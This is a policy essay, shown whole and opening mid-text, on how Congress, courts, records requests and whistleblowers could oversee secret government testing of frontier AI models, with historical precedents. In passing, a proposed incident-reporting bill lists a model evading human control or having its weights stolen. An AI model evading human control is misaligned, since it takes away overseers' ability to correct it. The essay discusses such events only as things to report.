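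The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation" (quoted in Intelligence Community News, *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations*). It also found the programme illegal, and its chairman, David Medine, explained why to a House committee (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). The law the government relied on let the FBI obtain existing records relevant to a particular investigation. But the NSA, not the FBI, was collecting the records, and it was collecting nearly everybody's without any particular investigation in mind and making companies hand over new ones daily. The board also concluded that the collection violated a second statute, on the privacy of electronic communications.

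The board saw no evidence of bad faith. It blamed the NSA's violations of the court's rules on the programme's technical complexity and huge scale. In AI testing, the most likely problem is also an honest error in something complicated, which a reviewer looking only for misconduct would miss.

Three of the board's five members accepted the report's conclusions and two dissented, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*, though all five supported ten of the twelve recommendations. Leahy (2014), then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, pointed out that a separate group appointed by President Obama had also found that the programme had not been essential. The board couldn't end the programme itself. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, after a federal appeals court had also found it unlawful.

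So people with clearances can overturn a secret claim of effectiveness and explain their finding in public. But the board did this only after Edward Snowden's leak. Its part-time members had started work in August 2012, and before the leak they had chosen a different surveillance law as a priority. A reviewer of AI tests would need a standing list of every test, or it might not examine one until someone leaked it. It would also need technical staff, since deciding whether a simulated network is realistic is harder than counting the investigations that a programme helped.

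The board couldn't simply take on the job today. Its legal remit is counterterrorism, and most cyber testing of commercial models falls outside that. It also had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, and in January 2025 Trump's firings of Democratic members left it without the three it needs for a quorum. Its staff can still produce useful reports, though these don't carry the authority of a vote by members of both parties. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a detailed staff report published in April 2026 on another surveillance programme found that the FBI's searches for information about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025.

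Two of the fired members are challenging their removal in court. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported in November that their lawyer had told a federal appeals panel that Congress meant the board to be independent when it moved the board out of the president's office and deleted a crucial clause from its statute. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) warns that the case could affect other agencies. If the president wins, Congress couldn't rely on fixed terms to protect a similar board for AI tests. It would have more reason to give the job to the Government Accountability Office, whose head he can't fire, and to give that office a firm right to see the NSA's records.

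## Oversight by Congress

Congress can cut a programme's funding or change the law it runs under, which auditors can't do even when they find a fault in a test. But Congress has to find out in time to use these powers, and the June order doesn't require anyone to tell it anything.

### From a routine report to a cut in funds

A committee usually starts with the mildest tool, a reporting duty, which requires an agency to send the same information on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has asked for it. The duty has to be in the statute itself, because the instructions committees put in the reports that accompany bills aren't law, although agencies usually follow them.

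Closed briefings are quicker to arrange. According to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called on 14 September for officials to brief the whole Senate in secret. The briefing would cover the testing of frontier models, China's supply of advanced chips and the danger that attackers would use AI against American infrastructure. It would help senators who know little about the subject, but it is a poor way to check a test because officials choose what to show and take the slides away afterwards.

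A committee that wants more information can request documents, such as the August framework, the test instructions and the NSA director's written designations. Whether it gets them depends partly on who asks. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on 6 October that two Democratic senators wanted answers about industry influence on the framework. Their party was in the minority, so they could not force a reply. Even Ted Budd, whose party controlled the Senate, could only ask when he wrote about CAISI's missing reports.

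A subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, normally needs the approval of the committee's chair or a majority of its members, so the president's party can often prevent one. Enforcing a subpoena against officials is slow. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021. The president can also claim executive privilege, and the Justice Department doesn't prosecute officials who withhold material on that ground. AI companies can't claim executive privilege, so if the White House refused to describe its dealings with OpenAI, a committee could subpoena the company's emails about the release date.

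Once Congress has the documents, it needs people who can understand them. Members can see classified material because of their office, but their aides need clearances, and few aides outside the specialised committees have the access that NSA material usually requires. A committee checking the benchmark would need at least one cleared person who can read a model's logs. It could borrow someone from a national laboratory if it can't compete with industry salaries.

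Congress can punish delay by withholding money, without going to court. In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, it held back a quarter of the travel budget of the defence secretary's office until he gave the armed services committees unedited video of military strikes on suspected drug boats. The June order makes this harder because it relies on existing appropriations, and Congress can't easily withhold money from a programme that has no budget line of its own. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money in its 2027 budget for the order's new clearinghouse for AI vulnerabilities, and that it was unclear what resources the benchmarking would need.

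The last tool is an expiry date. Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in June 2015 partly because the law behind it was expiring, and the whole authority would have lapsed if Congress had done nothing. Executive orders normally have no expiry date, but Congress could include one if it put model review into a statute. However, a deadlocked Congress could let a useful testing programme lapse, and officials can use that threat to push through a renewal with few changes.

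### Whether a benchmark counts as intelligence

The National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities, including significant planned ones, even if the committees don't ask. But the act barely defines "intelligence activities", specifying only that they include covert action and financial intelligence.

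The duty arguably covers the NSA's benchmark. The executive order on intelligence that President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, which is still in force, defines intelligence activities as whatever the intelligence agencies do under the order's authority, and it gives the NSA the job of protecting sensitive government networks. But testing an American company's product collects no information about a foreign power, and the 1976 resolution that created the Senate committee defines intelligence activities mostly in terms of foreign countries and threats from them. The June order also presents the benchmark as cybersecurity and has the NSA share the work with the Treasury and Homeland Security.

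The broader reading seems better, because the NSA is likely to use what it learns from these models in its own operations. But the executive branch's lawyers decide first, and a committee can't dispute a decision not to tell it about an activity it doesn't know exists. Congress could settle which reading applies with one sentence in a statute.

If the narrower reading is right, the benchmark falls between committees.

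| Part of the system | Committees that oversee it | What they receive without asking |
|---|---|---|
| NSA as an intelligence agency | House and Senate Intelligence | Notice of the benchmark only if it counts as an intelligence activity |
| NSA as part of the defence department | House and Senate Armed Services | Written notice of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours, which wouldn't cover a test |
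| CISA | House Homeland Security; Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Nothing specific to the benchmark |
| CAISI | House Science, Space, and Technology; Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Nothing specific to the benchmark |
| Export-control letters, such as the one to Anthropic | House Foreign Affairs; Senate Banking | An annual report on export controls as a whole |

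Even the broader reading changes only the first row, so the committees that know most about AI companies and civilian testing would still have to ask for information.

### Telling eight people

An agency can meet a duty to inform Congress by telling only a few members. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit notice of a covert action to eight members: the party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

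The law doesn't offer this exception for other intelligence activities, but after 2001 President George W. Bush's administration told only a similarly small group about the NSA's warrantless surveillance. After a briefing in July 2003, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand. He said that because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff, he couldn't evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. When newspapers revealed the surveillance in 2005, the White House answered that it had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times.

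There are reasons to keep the group small. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* recounts Senator Arthur Vandenberg's 1945 argument that the executive and the military would more readily trust a small committee with atomic secrets. Since 2010 the president has had to give written reasons for limiting notice of a covert action, and the rest of the committee must get a general description. But a busy senator without staff or notes would find a model evaluation at least as hard to judge as Rockefeller found the wiretaps. If an official told her that a model had succeeded in three of ten runs, she probably wouldn't know that she needed to ask about the tools, the scoring and the confidence interval.

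### The Fermi reactor

In 1956 Congress had a similar dispute with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. A group of companies led by Detroit Edison's president, Walker Cisler, wanted to build the Enrico Fermi reactor, a fast breeder designed to make more fuel than it used, on Lake Erie near Detroit.

The commission asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, to review the design. On 6 June the panel replied that there was too little information to be confident that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It could not rule out that a melting core would breach the containment building. It also noted that nobody had fully explained the instability of an earlier experimental breeder, and asked for more experiments.

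The commission kept the letter to itself. While defending the pace of the nuclear programme before a House appropriations subcommittee on 28 June, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, mentioned that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. His agency had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the panel's conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee because he wanted more money for safety research. He also shared the conclusions with Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

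Anderson was furious because the law entitled his committee to be "fully and currently informed" about the commission's work, and another committee had heard about the letter first. He requested a copy. The commission sent one on 13 July but asked him to treat it as "administratively confidential", and he sent it back. When Michigan's governor asked for the letter, the commission refused.

The commission's officials withheld the letter because they thought that advisers would be less candid if their advice might become public, and that the letter would mislead anyone who read it without knowing the discussions around it. The second concern had some merit, since Harvey Brooks, who led the panel's work on fast reactors, told the staff that the letter was a compromise and that he belonged to a more optimistic minority. But the commission could have published his explanation with the letter.

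On 1 August three commissioners voted for a conditional construction permit and Murray voted against it. He wanted the press release to mention that the vote was split, and the others refused. The company got its permit on 4 August, four days before the groundbreaking.

Anderson kept pressing through the autumn. The commission drafted a new public records rule that exempted internal documents, and its general counsel said the exemption would also apply to requests from the Joint Committee. The commission gave in after members of the reactor safety panel agreed to release the letters, though Strauss insisted that this set no precedent. Congress then passed *Pub. Law 85-256* (1957), which became law on 2 September 1957 and required hearings on reactor applications and notice in the Federal Register. It also made the panel permanent by statute and required it to report on the safety of each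 power reactor application. These reports had to be public, except where classification prevented it.

The law came too late to affect the Fermi permit. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The containment held and nobody was hurt, so the commission's optimism about that was justified. But Brooks had also warned in 1956 that a new kind of reactor was likely to produce surprises, many of them from details that looked trivial.

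### A powerful committee with a favourite technology

Congress won this dispute largely because the Joint Committee had unusual powers. It had nine members from each chamber and sole jurisdiction over atomic bills, and after 1954 it could demand atomic information from any agency. It averaged about 20 staff, while Congress limited most committees to four professional and six clerical employees. From 1963 it also wrote the yearly authorisation for everything the commission did.

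Some of this would suit AI testing. One committee with technical staff could follow a model from submission to release, whereas each present committee sees only part of the process. The 1957 law is the more useful precedent, because it required publication by default and allowed secrecy only as an exception. Congress could apply the same rule to the NSA's test findings. It could also require officials to record dissent, which would have informed Michigan of Murray's objection without relying on him to read the letter aloud.

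Other parts don't carry over to AI. The commission issued permits, so Congress could attach hearings and reports to each application, but the June order disclaims any power to license. The committee could hold up some of the commission's decisions through the legislative veto, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. Most members of Congress left atomic matters to the committee because they knew little about them, whereas many members now want a say over AI.

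The committee's monopoly on information also kept the rest of Congress ignorant. Stuart Symington spent 18 years on the Senate Armed Services Committee without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. Three years later, Congress passed his bill requiring the committee's members to report to both chambers every year, as the Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974) explained to President Gerald Ford.

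By then many people thought the nuclear programme had captured the committee. Its members believed in nuclear power and often pushed the commission to build more than it wanted to. Symington was shocked by the influence of Hyman Rickover, the admiral who promoted nuclear submarines. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster" for the industry, and Congress abolished the committee the next year.

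Like the Joint Committee, an AI committee could end up promoting the technology it oversees. Its members might see their job as helping American models beat Chinese ones, and the people they met most often would work for the NSA or the AI companies. Congress could limit how long members serve, which it never did for the Joint Committee, and reserve some seats for members of committees with no stake in the technology's success. Neither measure would help much if every member were enthusiastic about the technology.

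In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks suggested a joint intelligence committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Senate changed its committees without adopting the idea. The Congressional Research Service noted that the existing intelligence committees already had the "fully and currently informed" wording, copied from the atomic law, and asked whether they were using the power properly or whether it no longer had the same force. A new AI committee would face that question too. The wording gave the Joint Committee a legal claim to information, but it took persistent members like Anderson to make the Atomic Energy Commission respect that claim.

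### What Congress did in 2026

Members of both parties complained about the administration's approach, though they didn't all want the same thing. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in early August lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" AI strategy while technology companies proposed ways to keep their federal contracts. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, asked for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers and cyber experts. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted members to meet with AI executives. Such meetings could teach officials and legislators a lot, but the companies have an interest in describing the risks their own way.

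In its July briefing, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release. It also suggested considering how the action against Anthropic would affect companies' willingness to cooperate. Congress had settled neither question by the time members left to campaign for the November elections.

The most ambitious proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released two days after Trump signed the order. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it would have required large developers to write plans for dealing with risks before releasing new models, and to report critical safety incidents to CAISI. The 269-page draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating model development, a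 condition of much of its Republican support. According to LawAI, Obernolte had searched for months for a Democrat who would accept that compromise, and Trahan agreed after seeing what Anthropic's Mythos could do. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected the bill to fail because of opposition from parts of the industry and members of Congress.

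The two then turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also create a confidential channel for developers or members of the public to report incidents. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, criticised the bill for keeping the channel while dropping the draft's protections for employees who use it. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September.

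Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give Congress a place in the reporting. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June because the country had no "clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong", according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Developers of designated models would have seven days to tell the Commerce Secretary about events such as a model evading human control, the theft of its weights, or the discovery that it could seriously help attackers break into infrastructure. They would also have to report near misses, where only luck prevented an incident. The maximum penalty would be $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

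The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is weaker on informing Congress. The Secretary must inform the Speaker, the House minority leader, the two Senate party leaders and six committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The list leaves out every committee's senior minority member and the chairs of the Armed Services committees, which oversee the NSA's parent department. The Secretary must inform the recipients "of" each report but doesn't have to hand it over or let their staff see it.

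There also seems to be a drafting mistake. The second deadline, 30 days, refers to a paragraph that covers only supplemental reports. On a literal reading, a first report that isn't urgent might never reach Congress.

The bill would also leave a gap around classified testing because it gives the NSA no duty to report. If the agency discovered a dangerous ability and didn't tell the developer, the developer would have nothing to report. The bill would generally bar governments from using a company's report to regulate it or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting law itself or respond to a risk. That should encourage candour, but members of Congress would have to find independent evidence before they could expect an agency to act against a careless developer.

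In July the bill had one sponsor and no amendments, and it had not moved beyond referral to committee (LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, 2026). The Senate had its own proposal to improve the tracking of AI incidents, introduced on 21 July (AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, 2026). A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department update Congress every year (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). At the pace of recent releases, a yearly update would describe models that companies had already replaced.

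Any of these bills that hasn't become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The annual defence and intelligence authorisation bills are a more reliable route, because Congress regularly uses both to give agencies new reporting duties and has passed a defence authorisation every year since 1961, often with the intelligence bill attached. A clause in the final text for fiscal year 2027 could close the gap around the benchmark even if every AI bill failed.

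### A reporting clause, and a test for it

The following draft could go into either authorisation bill. It includes lists of models and dates because an auditor would need them, and an item on disagreement based on Murray's vote.

> (a) Within 30 days after each quarter ends, the Director of the National Security Agency shall report on frontier model testing to the House and Senate committees on intelligence, armed services, homeland security and appropriations, and to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. (b) For each model, the report shall state when the agency received it and finished testing it, whether the company offered it voluntarily, whether the Director designated it, and why. It shall include any written disagreement from an official whom the Director had to consult, and any federal request to delay or limit the model's release, with the legal authority for that request.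 (c) The Director shall notify the same committees within seven days of learning that a test affected an outside system, or that an error may have changed a designation. (d) The report shall be unclassified and may have a classified annex. Every member of these committees, and cleared staff whom the chair or senior minority member names, may read the annex and keep notes in the committee's secure rooms. (e) If a report is more than 30 days late, the agency may not pay for the Director's official travel until it arrives. (f) The agency may not spend money on designating models after 31 December 2029 unless Congress renews this section.

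The penalty withholds travel funds because withholding the testers' budget would make the tests worse. Many committees would receive the annex, and each extra reader increases the risk of a leak, so the annex should contain findings and reasons but leave out the test questions.

The clause should require a report detailed enough that a member with one cleared aide and an hour to read it can decide what to do the next morning. If the report said only that the agency "continued to engage with industry on several models and identified no significant concerns", she couldn't ask a specific question about it, let alone draft an amendment.

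Suppose an entry shows that the NSA received a model on 4 February and finished testing it on 21 March, 45 days later. The director did not designate it, and the head of CISA disagreed in writing. On 10 March a Commerce official asked the company to wait, without citing legal authority. The member could ask the head of CISA to explain the disagreement in a closed hearing, ask Commerce what authority its official had relied on, and propose a firm deadline. Her aide could ask why the tests took 15 days longer than the order's 30-day review allows. They couldn't tell from the entry whether the mock network was realistic, but they would know which test to send to an auditor.

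A senator in the minority party couldn't call a hearing herself, but she could still delay the confirmation of the next NSA director. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, did this in late 2023, and the agency agreed to disclose that it bought some records of Americans' internet use. He could demand that disclosure because he already knew what to ask for.

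## Challenging a decision: courts, records requests and whistleblowers

A senator who wants an answer about a decision on a frontier model can delay a nomination to get it. Everyone else who objects has to go to a judge, a records officer or an inspector general, any of whom can reject the challenge without considering whether the decision was right. The table shows the usual path for four kinds of challenger.

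| Challenger | Route | First obstacle | Likely remedy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a restricted model | Lawsuit, or an appeal inside Commerce | Export-control law excludes ordinary court review | Reasons and a fresh decision | Weeks for an emergency order, often years for a final ruling |
| Customer who loses access | Lawsuit against the government | Proving that officials caused the loss | An end to the restriction, but no money | The restriction may end before a judge rules |
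| Researcher or journalist | Records request, then a lawsuit | Exemptions for secrets and internal advice | Some pages, or a list of refusals | 20 working days by law, often far longer |
| Employee who sees wrongdoing | Inspector general, Congress or a state official | Limits on who may hear a secret | An investigation | Three weeks to reach Congress, on paper |

### A developer with a restricted model

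A company that wants to overturn a federal decision usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can cancel a decision that breaks the law, or one that is "arbitrary and capricious" because officials ignored the evidence or had no sensible reason. But the company can challenge only final agency action. Under the Supreme Court's 1997 decision in *Bennett v. Spear*, an action is final if the agency has finished its decision-making and the decision has legal consequences.

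Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic had obvious legal consequences because he threatened criminal penalties in it. A phone call asking a company to wait has none, and a designation by the NSA director probably has none either, because it puts no duty on the developer. The June order also gives the director no criteria, so a judge would have little to measure his decision against. Officials who make requests therefore face fewer lawsuits than officials who give orders, whether or not that is why they prefer requests.

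Lutnick issued the letter under the Export Control Reform Act, and Congress exempted officials' functions under that act from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that an is-informed letter takes effect immediately, with no chance to comment first. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) in its records lawsuit.

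A developer can still argue that an export restriction violates the Constitution or falls outside the statute, but the second argument is hard to win. In an ordinary case, the judge interprets the statute independently, so the developer could win by showing that chatting with a model isn't an export. It could cite the export bureau's past advice on cloud software and a bill the House passed in January to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein mentions. Without ordinary review, the developer must show that the official acted entirely beyond his powers and against a specific prohibition, so Lutnick could win even if he misread the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of a football game.

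Export regulations also allow an internal appeal within 45 days to the under secretary who runs the export bureau, Jeffrey Kessler. He defended the Fable decision before Congress, and his boss signed the letter.

Anthropic got much further in a dispute that didn't involve export law. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and failed to give it the notice that due process requires, and that the designation was arbitrary. She did not accept its separation-of-powers claim (FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). Lin relied heavily on officials' statements at the time. She also noted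 that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, which made little sense if it feared sabotage (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*).

The federal appeals court in Washington had earlier refused to suspend the designation in a parallel case. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*, the court deferred to military decisions during the conflict with Iran. So a company can't predict how far judges will defer to the government on security. Its chances are best when officials have contradicted themselves in public, but a company that has only an unexplained classified score will rarely have such evidence.

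The government can also invoke the state-secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a lawsuit if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege. The case usually continues without the evidence, but a judge may dismiss it if the parties can't argue it fairly without the secret. A developer that thinks the NSA mis-scored its model would need the test logs to prove it, so if the privilege kept them out, the developer would probably lose whether the case continued or was dismissed.

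The best precedent for a developer comes from the same appeals court in Washington. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Congress had barred the courts from reviewing the president's decision, but *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure as unfair. Before taking the company's property, the government had to tell Ralls about the decision, give it the unclassified evidence, and let it respond, but the government could withhold the classified evidence.

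Under this rule, Anthropic could have demanded a written account of the bypass that Amazon found. Before it had to switch Fable 5 off, it could then have shown that weaker models did the same things. Commerce could reasonably reply that Ralls already owned the wind farms, whereas courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners. It could also reply that the government may act first in an emergency and hear the company afterwards. Even winning might not help much. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, whereas Ralls waited 22 months for a ruling that gave it a fairer procedure but didn't cancel the order to sell, and it later settled.

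War on the Rocks published a proposal for an emergency power much like the temporary one Conner wants Congress to consider. It would provide for judicial review and put the burden of proof on the government. Such a law would also have to stop Commerce from using the export statute to avoid that review. Otherwise, officials would have a strong incentive to keep sending letters.

### A customer who loses access

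Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June over the Fable letter. Legion is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada, so Lutnick's ban applied to them directly. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had gone beyond what the export statute allows (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)).

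To have standing, a customer must show a concrete injury that the government caused and a court can fix. Legion's Canadian programmers made this fairly easy to show. A customer with only American staff would find it harder, because Lutnick left Americans free to use the models and Anthropic itself switched them off. A judge might still hold the government responsible, since the shutdown was a predictable result of the letter. UK AISI also lost access while evaluating the models, but a British government body would be very unlikely to sue its main ally.

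Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, which let the government argue that there was nothing left to decide. A judge can still hear such a case if the government might do the same thing again, and in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) the Supreme Court required the government to show that it won't. Legion has a reasonable argument, because Lutnick never gave up his legal theory. But the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't provide for damages, so even a customer who wins can't recover what it lost during the shutdown.

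Customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 had no order to challenge, because officials had only made a request. In the closest precedent, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, claimed that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to drop it as a customer after a school shooting. By its account, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if they cut their ties with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them in order to punish or suppress someone's speech. Courts consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Kessler's warning to companies at the July hearing would be useful evidence of a threat.

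*Vullo* is about free speech, though, and an official who delays a model because it is good at hacking isn't punishing anyone's opinions unless security is a pretext. The customer must also prove that the pressure caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, social-media users lost because they couldn't show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had led platforms to restrict their posts. OpenAI's customers would have stronger evidence, since the company said publicly that it limited the release at the government's request. But in 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

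### Lawyers who can see the secret evidence

In any of these lawsuits, the judge may read classified evidence that only the government's lawyers can explain to her. The court could also bring in an outside lawyer with a clearance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually hears only from the government when deciding whether to approve secret surveillance, has had a panel of such lawyers since 2015. Congress requires the court to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate.

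Outside lawyers have made a difference in some cases. In 2018, after they argued against the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted communications, the court found those procedures inadequate. The government appealed and lost on the main point about record-keeping, and the FBI had to start documenting its searches for Americans more carefully.

The outside lawyers had no part in the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to the court. A new legal question triggers an appointment, but the problem here was false and missing facts. Most disputes over an AI test would also be about facts, such as whether a crashed server made a model look weaker than it is.

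These lawyers advise the court, so they don't represent the target and can't appeal on their own. A 2024 law also limited them to the issues that the court identifies. A developer would need someone more like a British special advocate, a cleared lawyer who represents one party's interests in the closed part of a case. But special advocates generally can't speak freely with the person they represent once they have seen the secret material. A lawyer who noticed an odd setting in the NSA's logs, for example, couldn't ask the company's engineers whether it mattered.

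AI companies can partly solve this problem because some of their engineers could get clearances. A workable rule would give the company a cleared lawyer and a cleared engineer of its choice, and let the lawyer appeal. The NSA could reasonably object that the engineer might use what she learned to train the next model. The rule could bar her from that work for a year or two, or the company could choose an engineer from a national laboratory instead.

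### A researcher or journalist who wants the rules

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act without giving a reason. The agency normally has 20 working days to answer, and the requester can sue if it doesn't. When Protect Democracy requested the August framework on 7 August, it asked for priority treatment because new models were already going through the review. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) added that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

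The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of its limited resources. Commerce's export bureau and the Treasury did not respond to the request for priority, and the White House science office asked the group to send its request another way. Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September. In the complaint, it said it wanted no classified information, only the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". It asked the court to order the agencies to hand over the records, or a list explaining what they were withholding, by 30 September.

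The two sides narrowed the request to four items in mid-September, and on 30 October the government refused to release anything. The most detailed account is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a little-known site called Bot Mutiny. It describes the government's letter and index, which cover 30 records totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

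The government relied on four exemptions. Exemption 1 protects properly classified records, and the government claimed it for the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. That claim is hard to reconcile with what happened in August, when a White House official said the framework was unclassified and his colleagues presented it to companies. If it was classified then, everyone who saw it should have had a clearance. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but Executive Order 13526 requires them to do so document by document and to involve senior leadership. The judge should ask when officials classified the framework and who approved the classification.

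Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share threat information with the government without making it public. The Act fits a company's report of a security flaw much better than it fits a rulebook that officials wrote.

Exemption 4, for confidential commercial information, is probably the government's best argument. The government applied it to 28 records, mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, and said the names came from confidential customer lists. Companies do usually keep such lists private. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, which analyzed the June order, had noted that the confidentiality terms would matter to developers facing public disclosure requests. But the exemption wouldn't obviously cover the criteria for choosing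 partners, if officials had written any down.

Exemption 5 protects legal advice, presidential communications and discussions that come before a decision. It suits one of the withheld records, a draft executive order from May, but fits a finished framework poorly. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies can't use this exemption to hide the rules they apply. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, argued that the agencies carrying out the framework have no executive privilege (The Daily Signal's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026)). His argument may be too simple for offices that advise the president directly, but it is a good one against the Treasury.

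The refusal still revealed that the emails about trusted partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. When asked for records of the programme's legal authority, the government identified only the draft order.

A judge can read the seven pages privately and order the government to release all or part of them. But judges usually accept a plausible explanation of why a document is classified, and an appeal could add a year or more. By then officials may have replaced the framework.

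In early September, more than 25 other organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, emphasises that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. CBS News also reported a letter from the Center for Democracy and Technology, possibly the same letter. The centre's Tim Harper said the public had a right to know how the government interprets the law. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The White House could ignore the letters, but the lawsuit at least made it list what it was withholding and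 why.

Requesters can also use the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires committees of outsiders that advise officials to hold open meetings and give the public access to their records. Three watchdog groups sued under it on 2 November over Project Meridian, a Pentagon technology panel whose leaders include Elon Musk. Three weeks later a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records, calling its work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" (International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026)). The act could apply to a standing group of AI executives who advise on the framework, but not to the Super Intelligence Force if all its members are federal officials.

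### An employee who sees wrongdoing

If employees of CAISI, the NSA and the company that made a model all learned that testers had thrown out the model's successful runs so that it would avoid designation, they would have very different rights.

The CAISI employee has the most protection. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, she can report a violation of law, gross mismanagement or a serious danger to public safety to almost anyone, including a journalist. But if the information is classified or a statute forbids its disclosure, she has to use an authorised channel such as an inspector general. If her bosses punish her, she can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that investigates retaliation, and eventually go to court.

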